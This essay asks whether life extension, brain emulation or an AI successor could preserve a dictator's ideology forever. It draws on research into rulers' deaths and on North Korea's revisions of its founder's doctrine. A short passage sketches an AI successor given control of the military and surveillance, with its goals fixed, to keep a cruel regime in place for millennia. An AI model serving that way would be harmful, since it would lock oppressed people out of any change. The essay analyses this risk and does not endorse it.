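# Could AI successors or radical life extension preserve a founder's ideology indefinitely?

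## How revolutionary regimes moderate, and what could stop it

Several revolutionary dictatorships of the twentieth century moderated after the man who had shaped them died. Moderation here means a lasting fall in a regime's repression, hostility or doctrinal zeal, whether or not the regime survives. After Joseph Stalin died in 1953, his eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the basic structure of the Soviet state but killed far fewer people and released most of the prisoners from the labour camps. Within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had let Chinese farming return to private hands in all but name. *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), treats both episodes as evidence about what keeps such regimes going.

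Stalin and Mao both died of illness in old age. Would the Soviet Union have softened if Stalin had not aged? Would it have softened if he had died but left an AI system with his authority, built to decide as he would have decided? The same questions arise for any founder, meaning the person whose ideology forms the basis of a regime, a movement or an organisation. (Lenin founded the Soviet state, but the order that softened after 1953 was largely Stalin's, so Stalin fills the founder's place in this example.)

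An answer has to distinguish three outcomes. *Regime survival* means the same ruling organisation stays in power. *Doctrinal continuity* means the official beliefs, and what people must profess, stay the same. *Harshness* is the amount of killing, imprisonment and fear. In the Soviet Union, harshness fell steeply after Stalin, while the Communist Party ruled for another 38 years under much the same creed. In China the party still rules, but Deng gave up much of Mao's doctrine along with the terror. Caplan also imagines a case that no country has yet reached, in which harshness falls while both regime and doctrine last, because psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering have made people so docile that their rulers can achieve everything they want without much violence.

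### Two mechanisms

The leader-death mechanism begins while the dictator is still alive. His officials carry out ruinous policies whether or not they believe in them, because drawing attention to a disaster comes close to disloyalty. Myron Rush, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, held in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship must go through a cycle of stable rule, succession crisis, and then either a settlement or the end of the political system. After the dictator dies, the winner of the succession crisis has less personal stake in the old policies and can see the harm they did, so he drops the most harmful ones. He can also blame them on his predecessor, which the dictator himself could not do. Under Khrushchev, the party officially portrayed Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised the faithful at home and abroad and made a return to his methods harder to defend.

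Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* records one explanation for why a dictator's heir might be milder. A reader in Caplan's online book club on George Orwell's *1984* argued that a dictator spends his career destroying anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so only gentler people remain when he dies. This surely explains some cases, but not all, since Stalin was himself a successor and killed far more people than Lenin did. A ruler's death allows policy to change, but it can become either milder or harsher.

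In generational turnover, also called cohort replacement, a society's views shift as people born in one span of years die and younger people with other experiences replace them. This doesn't depend on the death of any particular person. People who join a revolutionary party before it wins are taking a serious risk for something they believe in. Their grandchildren may join the same party because membership leads to a good flat and a good job. In his replies to the book club, Caplan says revolutions select "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", whereas a settled regime attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. As the Soviet leadership aged, it had more and more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take charge, and in 1985 it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. He lost control of his limited reforms, the satellite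 states broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

The two mechanisms do not always occur together. Khrushchev had made his career under Stalin, and Deng was a veteran of the Chinese revolution, so the changes of the 1950s and the late 1970s came from men of the old generation whom a leader's death had freed to act. Caplan thinks China was very lucky in this, because a second Maoist could easily have won while the founding generation was still in place. Gorbachev's reforms look much more like the result of generational turnover. The difference matters for any technology that blocks only one of the two mechanisms.

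The German sociologist Max Weber described a related process early in the twentieth century. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he divides legitimate authority into three types: legal authority, which rests on rules; traditional authority, which rests on custom; and charismatic authority, which rests on devotion to one person's exceptional sanctity, heroism or character. Charismatic authority cannot directly outlive that person, as the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* explains. If the followers want the organisation to last, they need an orderly way to choose the next leader, usually inheritance or a system of offices and rules. Weber called this the routinization of charisma. Routinization changes why people obey, but a hereditary or bureaucratic regime can still be brutal. Weber also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Charisma, Routinization of*, that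 charismatic relationships which are to be more than transitory "cannot remain stable", so even a founder who never died might see his movement become an administration.

### Caplan on succession

Caplan mainly asks whether the short life of totalitarianism was "inherent or accidental". A totalitarian regime is usually defined as one that sets out to remake human beings, with a single party enforcing an all-embracing ideology through police terror and control of the press, the army and the economy. An authoritarian regime also concentrates power but leaves people some private life, and such regimes have often lasted a long time. There is little reason to worry about permanent totalitarianism if it is inherently short-lived, but if its past failures were accidental, later rulers could learn from them.

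Caplan thinks the Nazi, Soviet and Chinese regimes fell or moderated mostly by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese communism then changed course because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the system had stopped working. He points out that communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his view, the two regimes could have avoided the risk of reform by taking succession more seriously. The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. In a blog post, Econlib (2010), Caplan wrote that Stalin in Gorbachev's place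 would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power.

Caplan argues that the heirs lost their resolve mainly because other countries existed. People in the freer world were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to notice because they travelled. A regime can keep this knowledge from its future leaders by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops borrowing foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals, perhaps so far that they can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would not face it, because there would be no other countries to envy or fear.

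Life extension would also ease the dilemma, because a ruler who needs no heir can let engineers and diplomats study abroad without worrying that one of them will inherit his office. Caplan finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power today if they had remained in peak condition.

Caplan concedes that the cases are few and that the Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one observation. His explanation of that collapse is also open to dispute. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, attributes the Soviet collapse to internal political pressure and economic exhaustion. If exhaustion would have pushed any leader in 1985 towards reform, an ageless Stalin would have faced the same pressure. Caplan's best reply is that the real Stalin endured far worse conditions without giving way. That is strong evidence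 that a determined ruler can keep a regime's harshness and doctrine fixed by himself, but weaker evidence that the regime would survive, because by Caplan's own argument a stagnant state eventually loses to its neighbours, whoever governs it.

His estimates support the same conclusion. He gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality is the only technology for which he gives separate figures, 3% if parents control it and 10% if governments do. He calls these numbers guesses, but in them political unification changes the risk much more than screening does. After reading the whole volume, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only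 one of its catastrophes that gave him pause.

### Three proposals for switching the mechanisms off

The most direct proposal is a ruler who does not age. Radical life extension is medicine that removes or greatly delays death from ageing, though not death from violence or accident. Whole-brain emulation is a computer copy of a particular brain that thinks as that person would, and it would have a similar result. No one can do either today. Both would lower the hazard, which is the chance per year that a sitting ruler loses office, but assassins, rivals and invading armies could still remove him. If only the ruler stopped ageing, his death from old age could no longer moderate the regime, but new generations would still replace the people under him.

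The second proposal lets the founder die and hands his authority, or a decisive part of it, to an AI successor, a system meant to act on his values. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, notes that AI systems do not die, so they could hold an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia. The dictator would give the system control of the military, surveillance and cybersecurity, and techniques such as digital error correction, which detects and repairs corrupted data, would keep its goals constant. This assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also assumes that there is no value drift, which is unintended change in what a person, an institution or an AI system aims at. Keeping the data in a file intact does not ensure that a system will keep applying its goals in the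 same way to situations the founder never imagined.

Uniform indoctrination targets the population, or at least the pool of future leaders. If every cohort learned the same doctrine in the same way and nothing afterwards disturbed it, each generation would hold the same beliefs as the last. Caplan discusses harsher related measures, such as using brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party. He doubts that better surveillance of ordinary people would make a regime last longer, because secret doubters at the top were always the greater danger. Indoctrination alone would not prevent succession crises, though the contenders might disagree about little except who should rule.

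Any of these could lead to value lock-in, where the values of those in power are very unlikely to change for a very long time. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk of totalitarian lock-in over about the next century at below 1%, though it is very uncertain about the figure. The estimate is low partly because a dictator trying to rule forever would have to solve hard technical problems while the rest of the world resisted.

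### Why persistence matters

Much of the recent interest in these technologies comes from writers who worry about the harm a permanent cruel regime could do. Althaus and co-authors focus on ideological fanaticism, which they define by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, fanatical actors caused 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, though they admit that many of their classifications are debatable.

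Internal protest has never brought down the most extreme revolutionary regimes. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Advanced AI might weaken both checks, death and invasion. It could strengthen a small state's defences enough to deter invasion, and radical life extension or brain emulation could let a dictator or a select elite rule indefinitely.

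Their fear is partly about what such rulers would want. The more control technology gives people over the world, the more outcomes depend on the intentions of the powerful, and some intentions are appalling. In an online survey, Althaus and co-authors asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed and also said, on separate questions, that the punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. These figures warrant considerable caution because only 1,084 of 3,082 participants met the inclusion criteria, the samples were not representative, and people who endorse creating hell in a survey would not necessarily create one.

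The same authors expect fanaticism to lose more often than it wins. It starts from a weak position, since the three states they class as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output. Fanatics make poor allies because each movement regards the others as enemies. Dogma also leads them into bad science and bad strategy. Nazi Germany's rejection of "Jewish physics", for example, hurt its nuclear programme. Most people prefer to live elsewhere, so talented people leave whenever the borders allow it. But fanatics seize power by force more readily, observe fewer moral limits and spend more on weapons, and they can steal the technology they fail to invent.

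All four disadvantages work slowly, through competition with more open societies. They would matter little if fanatics were the first to build AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Relying on them also means assuming that someone eventually wins the competition, but Althaus and co-authors take seriously a future in which no one does and fanatics hold a small territory permanently. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, yet it abuses its people with little fear of intervention, partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who tries to stop it.

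## What changes when a ruler dies in office

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Georgy Malenkov became head of government and shared power with Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police, and Khrushchev, who soon ran the party apparatus. On 27 March they issued an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, though it excluded most political ones. A week later they admitted that the police had invented the "Doctors' Plot", a supposed conspiracy of mostly Jewish physicians to murder Soviet leaders. Beria's colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December, and in February 1955 the other leaders forced Malenkov out. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed speech to a party congress in February 1956. But Stalin's heirs kept single-party rule, the planned economy and the collective farms, and they used Soviet tanks to put down a workers' rising in East Germany three months after his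 death.

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Hua Guofeng, his chosen successor, took over and within a month arrested the "Gang of Four", the radical leaders around Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. Hua did not intend to break with Mao, and in February 1977 the party press promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. But Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed the year before, returned to office in July 1977, and universities brought back competitive entrance examinations that winter. In December 1978 the party's Central Committee replaced class struggle with economic modernisation as its main task. By then Deng had more power than Hua. Most peasants still belonged to communes in early 1979, and Deng also limited political change. That March he declared that nobody could challenge the party's leadership or Mao Zedong Thought, and the police arrested Wei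 Jingsheng, who had put up a wall poster demanding democracy.

The first Soviet measures came within weeks of Stalin's death, far too soon for generational turnover to explain them. It is very unlikely that they would have come that spring if he had lived. Change took longer in China, where policy did not move very far until Mao's chosen heir had lost ground.

Caplan's argument about succession relies heavily on these two deaths, which are famous partly because so much changed afterwards. That makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. A fair test has to include the dictators whose deaths changed little.

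### Most regimes outlive the ruler

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz compared all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 with autocrats who left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts and term limits. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), they concluded that most changes of leader give an autocracy some chance of a change of regime, but that death in office does not. They give the main figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

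| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of exit | 6% | 32% |
| Share of fallen regimes that gave way to democracy | 30% | 46% |

Multiplying these out, about 4% of natural deaths led to democracy by the following year, against about 26% of other exits. That is roughly three countries out of 79. (An article by the same two, which appears as Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts regime survival at 92% for deaths between 1946 and 2014. Either figure supports the same conclusion.)

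Their explanation starts with the people around the ruler. A coup or a revolt happens because somebody powerful, or a great many people without power, wanted the ruler gone, but a natural death is not evidence of such opposition. Dictators who die naturally in office have ruled for 16 years on average, and by then their officials have mostly chosen to support them rather than challenge them. The officials still want the positions and income that the system gives them. They could lose everything in a fight over the succession, so they agree on someone who will protect their position. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to the prime minister without visible trouble.

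The same insiders can hold back an heir who wants change. Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father as president of Syria in 2000 and began by releasing political prisoners and loosening controls on the press and the internet. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, influential men from his father's regime obstructed these reforms.

A ruling party makes the handover easier because it gives ambitious people a reason to stay loyal and a place to bargain over the next leader. Regimes without a strong party or a politically active military collapsed after 22% of leaders' deaths, compared with 6% for more institutionalised regimes. Personalist dictatorships, where one man holds power without sharing it with a party or junta, collapse at a similar rate to the first group. Frantz says in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) that about 80% of them survive the leader's death.

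Rulers who die in office tend to be ones whose regimes were already stable, which is how Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the result. The gap between 87% and 43% therefore doesn't measure the effect of death itself. To find out what a regime would gain from a ruler who never died, we would need to compare regimes whose rulers died with similar regimes whose elderly rulers lived through the same year, rather than with countries that had just had a coup. The 87% figure is still strong evidence that dictatorships don't generally collapse when the dictator dies.

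Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's research is much weaker evidence about whether policies survive a ruler's death than about whether regimes do. They define a "regime" as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that definition, the Soviet regime was still intact in 1956 and the Chinese regime in 1979, despite all that had changed since Stalin and Mao died.

### Accidental deaths and economic growth

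It is hard to measure how much a leader matters because leaders rarely leave office at random. A bad economy can bring down a government and then recover for unrelated reasons, making the new leader seem responsible for the recovery. The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The economy doesn't determine when a leader has a stroke or dies in a plane crash, so if growth shifts unusually often around such deaths, the change of leader is probably the cause.

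They collected data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 suitable deaths. For each one they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of death. Growth varies a good deal anyway, so the test is whether it changed by more than chance would produce. If σ² is the normal yearly variance of a country's growth and T is the number of years in each average, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/T even when leaders are irrelevant. Jones and Olken divided each squared difference by that amount and took the mean over all the deaths, which gives a statistic J. If leaders don't matter, J should be about 1. If they do, then

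J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

where θ is the growth effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of his successor. J came out at 1.31. With ρ set to zero, this means that one standard deviation in leader quality is worth about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is very large for a single person. For the 29 autocrats J was 1.62 and the effect 2.1 points. For the 22 democrats J was 1.00, exactly what one would expect if the leader made no difference.

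Two checks support the view that the deaths caused the changes. Growth in the previous year did not predict when leaders died. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with the dates moved back five or six years, to times when no leader had died, the unusual changes disappeared.

However, growth changed little on average after a leader died. The mean change was −0.1 percentage points a year across the whole sample and +0.4 for autocrats. Growth rose a lot in some countries and fell a lot in others, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall.

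Mozambique had one of the clearest reversals. Samora Machel led the Frelimo guerrilla movement to power in 1975, set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land. The economy shrank by 7.7% a year under him, amid an insurgency and the flight of most Portuguese settlers. He died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Frelimo kept power throughout. So regime survival and a sharp break in policy are quite compatible, and here the man who died was the state's founder and the date was an accident. In China, which is also in the sample, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. (Stalin isn't in the sample.)

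Jones and Olken found strong leader effects in nine autocracies without political parties and no detectable effect in 15 that had them. This fits Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that regimes with strong parties get through a leader's death more easily, but it makes it harder to generalise from Stalin and Mao, who both ruled through enormous parties. Perhaps their purges left those parties unable to restrain them but still able to choose and obey a successor, though with samples this small that is only a guess.

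Other economists have challenged the contrast between autocrats and democrats. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few of these contributions were statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among those few. Average growth during a leader's tenure was a nearly useless measure of the leader's contribution, which makes the figures for Mao and Machel less persuasive as evidence about either man. These findings weaken the claim that leaders matter mainly in autocracies, but they don't show that leaders are irrelevant, because economists can detect an effect across many leaders' deaths without being able to tell which leaders mattered.

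### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Assassinations aren't randomly timed, because people try to kill rulers in troubled countries. But whether an attempt succeeds can depend on luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken therefore compared countries where an attempt succeeded with countries where one failed. According to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

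The 13-point difference between successful and failed assassinations isn't directly comparable with the roughly 4% of natural deaths that led to democracy, because a country can move towards democracy without becoming one. The countries also differ, since an autocrat targeted by assassins is less likely to leave behind contented insiders than one who dies in hospital. And some of the 13-point difference could come from rulers who survived an attempt and then tightened control. The assassination study is better evidence that removing an autocrat can cause political change, but natural deaths are closer to what life extension would prevent.

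### Repression and doctrine

Most people who say that the Soviet Union softened mean that it became less harsh, which growth and democracy don't measure directly. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) includes a more direct measure, repression. It covers 123 authoritarian regimes and 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies, and focuses on leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years. Democracy followed within a year in only 24% of those cases, and in 8% when the leader was also a personalist aged 65 or over. But repression tended to ease in the five years after a leader left, most of all after long personalist rule.

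This is the best statistical support for the idea that a regime can survive and still become milder, but there are two reasons for caution. The result covers every kind of exit, including deaths, revolts and resignations. Repression also tends to rise towards the end of a long reign, and it rose most under the leaders who went on to die in office, so Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that the later easing may be a return to normal. Stalin's last months, with the Doctors' Plot under way, fit that pattern. If that explanation is right, part of the improvement after a death is the end of a late surge in repression, and five years is too short to establish that the improvement lasts.

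These studies measure growth, inflation, armed conflict, coups and regime survival, but not ideology, so they don't show whether what officials had to profess changed after the ruler died. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no strong evidence of changes in government spending or trade. They also found no unusual change in armed conflict, though it is rare enough that they might have missed an effect. Even clear economic effects wouldn't settle the question, because economic performance and official ideology can change independently. Recent work hasn't filled the gap. *The power of ‘big brothers’* (2026), an article in the *International Political Science Review*, describes the role of autocrats in regime change as still largely unexamined in large samples, even though regime change is much easier to code than belief. The evidence on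 whether a ruler's doctrine survives his death still comes from individual histories.

### Successors can be worse

Succession makes policy less predictable, and the change can be for the worse, as when Stalin followed Lenin. In Ivory Coast, President Félix Houphouët-Boigny's death in 1993, after 33 years in power, opened the way for a divisive nationalism that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think contributed to the civil war nine years later. Assad's early reforms achieved little, and he became one of the most brutal rulers of his time. A ruler who never died would spare his country these risks, but would also remove any chance that a successor would govern better.

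How a ruler's death affects the harshness of a regime depends on how harsh the ruler was. Suppose that harshness works like leader quality in Jones and Olken's model, where ρ measures how closely successive rulers resemble each other. The successor to a ruler of average harshness is as likely to be harsher as milder. But if ρ is 0.5, the successor to a ruler three standard deviations harsher than average will, on average, be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That could be why moderation followed Stalin and Mao even though the deaths of autocrats in general produce no average improvement in growth. Loyal insiders raise ρ by choosing a successor who resembles the dead ruler. If the same ruler stayed in office forever, ρ would be 1, and an exceptionally cruel regime would lose its best chance of getting a less extreme ruler.

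## How North Korea has kept and changed its founder's doctrine

Kim Il-sung ruled North Korea from its founding in 1948 until his death in July 1994. His son Kim Jong-il ruled until he died in December 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong-un has ruled since. Both deaths were natural, and neither brought a reformer like Khrushchev or Deng to power. North Korea has tried harder than any other state to preserve its founder's ideology without new technology. Its rulers have revised the constitution and the party rules many times, and comparing the versions shows what happened to the doctrine, which the large studies of rulers' deaths don't measure.

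### Keeping the founder in charge

Kim Il-sung had seen Khrushchev denounce Stalin. A son had an obvious reason not to do the same to him, since the son's claim to rule came from his father. He had chosen Kim Jong-il as his heir by early 1974, which gave the son twenty years to deal with rivals while his father was alive to back him. That spared the regime most of the succession crisis that Rush expected in every personal dictatorship. Kim Jong-un had only about three years to prepare, and in 2013 he ordered the execution of his powerful uncle, Jang Song-thaek.

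The main code of loyalty is the Ten Principles for the Establishment of the One-Ideology System, which Kim Jong-il drafted in 1974 with the party ideologist Hwang Jang-yop. Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site on the North, calls them the closest thing the country has to a supreme law, above the constitution in practice. They require people to make Kim Il-sung's instructions their creed, obey them unconditionally, and pass his achievements down "from generation to generation". Kim Jong-il wrote the principles at least partly out of ambition. He was competing with an uncle for the succession, and according to Daily NK's *The Road to One-Man Dictatorial Rule*, he promoted one-man rule to win his father's favour.

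North Korean Economy Watch's *Kim Jong Il's Ten Principles* (2008) describes evaluation meetings that party members must attend every other day or every week, where they criticise themselves by the standard of the leader's teaching. There are also study competitions in which people must recite more than 100 pages of doctrine word for word, which they can do without believing it. Winners may receive a television, while losers face criticism from their workplace and the party.

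In 1998, after three years of official mourning, North Korea's parliament made the dead Kim Il-sung "eternal President of the Republic" and abolished the office of president. The preamble to that year's constitution, which appears in Constitute Project's *Korea (Democratic People's Republic of) 1972 (rev. 1998)*, calls the document a Kim Il-sung constitution. Columbia Law School's *1998* uses the scholars' term "necrocracy", a state ruled by the dead, and notes that no successor could take the founder's title. Kim Jong-il held the real power without that title, as chairman of the National Defence Commission, according to Cha and Han (2026) in *Implication of North Korea’s New Constitution*, a brief for the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

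The regime backs all this with force. Leaving the country without permission is a crime, and since 2020 the courts have been able to impose the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and music. About 1,000 North Koreans reached the South in 2019, but only 63 did in 2021, after the government sealed the border against Covid. The police also punish the relatives of political offenders, sometimes across three generations, so an official willing to risk his own life has to consider his children's too. Caplan's secret doubters at the top have the most to lose from this rule, but it didn't stop Hwang, who had helped to write the Ten Principles, from defecting to South Korea in 1997. His wife reportedly killed herself afterwards.

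### Changes made in the founder's name

Kim Il-sung revised his own doctrine while he lived, though his successors changed it much more. The 1948 constitution named Seoul as the capital because the North expected to liberate it one day, and in 1972 he changed the capital to Pyongyang. A 1992 revision removed the constitution's reference to Marxism-Leninism, which left juche, his doctrine of national self-reliance, as the state's only ideology.

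Kim Jong-il took over just before a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. He responded with *songun*, or "military-first" politics, which gave the army priority over everyone else, including the industrial workers who are supposed to lead a Marxist revolution. Official historians later traced songun to Kim Il-sung's guerrilla war against Japan, crediting the founder with a policy his son had adopted in an emergency. North Korea added songun to its constitution alongside juche in 2009.

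The same revision removed the word "communism". In the 1998 text, working people build socialism and communism, but since 2009 the article has listed only socialism. It still does in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, an English translation. The word returned outside the constitution in the party rules of 2021, which set communism as the ultimate goal.

Songun didn't last. In 2012, a few months after Kim Jong-il's death, the party renamed its ideology Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism, and in 2019 that label replaced juche and songun in the constitution's article on the state's guiding ideas. In Cha and Han's reading, the army had become a tool of "leader-first politics" by 2026. The new name's vagueness is useful to a third ruler because it commits him to two men who governed differently, and he can choose which to follow.

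The economy moved away from Kim Il-sung's model without much ideological argument. State rations collapsed during the famine, and people survived by trading. The government legalised markets in 2003, tried to break the traders with a currency reform in 2009, and then mostly let them work. In 2019 it removed the Taean system, Kim Il-sung's 1961 method of putting party committees in charge of factories, from the constitution. The replacement gives managers more freedom. Cha and Han found that the 2026 revision also deleted or weakened the old promises of no taxes, guaranteed jobs and comprehensive free medical care, which had long since stopped matching how people lived. The constitution still includes planning and state ownership, and Cha and Han expect state control of the economy to tighten. North Korea has tolerated markets, but its changes fall well short of Deng's reforms in China.

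NK News' *The party's 10 principles, then and now* describes an ideology that changes slowly and usually in small details, which was a fair description until the end of 2023.

### Giving up reunification

Reunification was the founder's central promise. Jeong's *Kim Jong-un erases an 80-year unification pledge* recounts that in August 1946 a deputy speaking for Kim Il-sung told the party's founding meeting that its mission was a unified, independent government for the whole peninsula. Kim Il-sung invaded the South in 1950 to bring this about, starting a war that killed more than two million people. His successors kept the goal in the constitution and the party rules.

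At a party meeting in December 2023, Kim Jong-un declared that the two Koreas were "two hostile states", and the following month he told parliament to remove unification from the constitution. Workers demolished the Arch of Reunification in Pyongyang, a monument to his grandfather's proposals. The Korea Daily's *North Korea new constitution* (2026) reports that state media changed a line of the national anthem, replacing an old poetic name for all of Korea with "this world". Parliament amended the constitution in October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. Article 2 now defines the country's territory as land bordering China and Russia to the north and "the Republic of Korea to the south", which is the South's name for itself.

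North Korea took its constitution offline in March 2024. South Korea published a copy of the new text in May 2026, but North Korea waited until November to post its own (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*).

The constitution has also lost much of its material on the founder. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) counts one appearance of Kim Il-sung's name, down from 21 in 2023. The preamble no longer calls him eternal president. Parliament also deleted the clause calling him the "founder of socialist Korea", as Financial News' *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026) notes, and dropped "socialist" from the document's title after 54 years. The party congress of February 2026 made similar cuts to the party rules, removing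 a pledge to "uphold the great leaders forever". The rules still include the names of both earlier Kims, but without the praise of their achievements.

The same revisions expanded Kim Jong-un's powers. He can now veto laws and, between sessions of parliament, dismiss its chairman. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) points out that parliament can no longer remove him.

### The living interpreter

Once a founder is dead and cannot object, someone else has to decide what his ideas require in situations he never faced, and a party that fears splits will let only one person decide. An official who quotes the founder against that person then counts as challenging the leader rather than defending the doctrine, and the Ten Principles forbid such a challenge. The rules that protect Kim Il-sung's teaching from everybody else therefore don't protect it from his heir, and stricter rules give the heir more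 freedom to change it.

Two clauses in the 2026 preamble set out this arrangement. Under one, Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism is the "sole guiding ideology", and under the other, the state runs all its affairs by "the ideas and intentions of the Leader". The preamble doesn't name the leader, but only a living one can form new intentions. Cha and Han conclude that Kim Jong-un now has sole authority to define what the ideology means. Any interpreter with final authority, whether a grandson or an AI successor, would have the same freedom to define a founder's ideology.

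However, North Korea's leaders could reinterpret the founder's words only so far. Official historians could plausibly credit songun to Kim Il-sung because he had been a guerrilla commander, but they could hardly claim that he wanted two permanent Korean states when he had gone to war to prevent that. Kim Jong-un would not have needed to delete the founder's texts if they could be made to mean anything. The Institute for the Study of War thinks he deleted them to remove these contradictions.

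He also waited to make the change until he had been in power for 12 years and had a nuclear arsenal. Jeong suggests that the change was delicate because a hereditary ruler who repudiates his ancestors weakens his own claim to rule. This is probably why the ideology still carries their names. Written doctrine seems to have delayed the change and made it riskier for him, but nobody could enforce the doctrine against him.

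### Drift without moderation

The regime has survived two successions and given up some of its founder's main goals, but it remains extremely harsh. United Nations investigators estimated in 2014 that North Korea's political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. In 2025 the UN's human rights office reported that control over the population had tightened during the previous decade. The 2026 party rules add punishments for members.

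A regime may not become gentler as its creed fades. Khrushchev and Deng dropped policies that were killing people, but Kim Jong-un dropped the promise of Korean unity, which made it easier to treat South Koreans as foreigners and their films as enemy material. Whether a change of doctrine reduces repression depends on which doctrine changes and whom the change helps.

North Korea also complicates Caplan's view that heirs lose their resolve when they see how much better people live abroad. Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland. He may have had more to lose than Gorbachev. Gorbachev could retire quietly in Moscow, but a Kim who let the system collapse might expect prison or worse. Kim's case suggests that an heir's personal stake matters as much as what he knows, though one example can't refute a general claim.

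Some South Korean experts think North Korea's foreign policy is starting to soften. The new constitution does not call the South an enemy, and Lee Jung-chul of Seoul National University told a conference that it laid the groundwork for "peaceful coexistence" (The Korea Times, 2026). 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026) instead predicts a long period of hostility, given the military build-up and Kim's rhetoric since the congress. The evidence so far favours 38 North's view. Kim called the South the "most hostile" state in the same month that parliament adopted the constitution (Kapoor, 2026, *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program*). He was still testing missiles in October.

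### Was the family the doctrine all along?

On another reading of this history, the core of the system was always rule by Kim Il-sung's family, and North Korea has preserved it almost perfectly through the deaths of two leaders. In this view, juche, songun, communism and reunification were ways of justifying family rule that each ruler could exchange for something more useful. Cha and Han treat all the constitutional revisions since 1972 as steps in concentrating power in the leader. The 2013 revision of the Ten Principles supports their interpretation, because it requires the party to carry on forever the "Baekdu bloodline", named after the mountain where official history places Kim Il-sung's guerrilla base.

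Kim Jong-un has given up the idea of one Korean nation and the language of peaceful unification, but perhaps not his grandfather's ambition to rule the whole peninsula. As Cha and Han point out, he has said that in a war the North should occupy and absorb the South.

This reading is right about what the regime protects first, but its test for preservation is too easy to pass. If the core of a doctrine is whatever its heirs kept, no heir can betray it. Hereditary rule was also not part of the original doctrine. A North Korean political dictionary of 1970 described hereditary succession as a reactionary custom of exploitative societies, and the next edition, in 1972, dropped the entry. Kim Il-sung did come to want his family to rule, but he also wanted a unified socialist Korea badly enough to start a war for it. His heirs have kept the family in power but changed much of what he thought the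 government was for.

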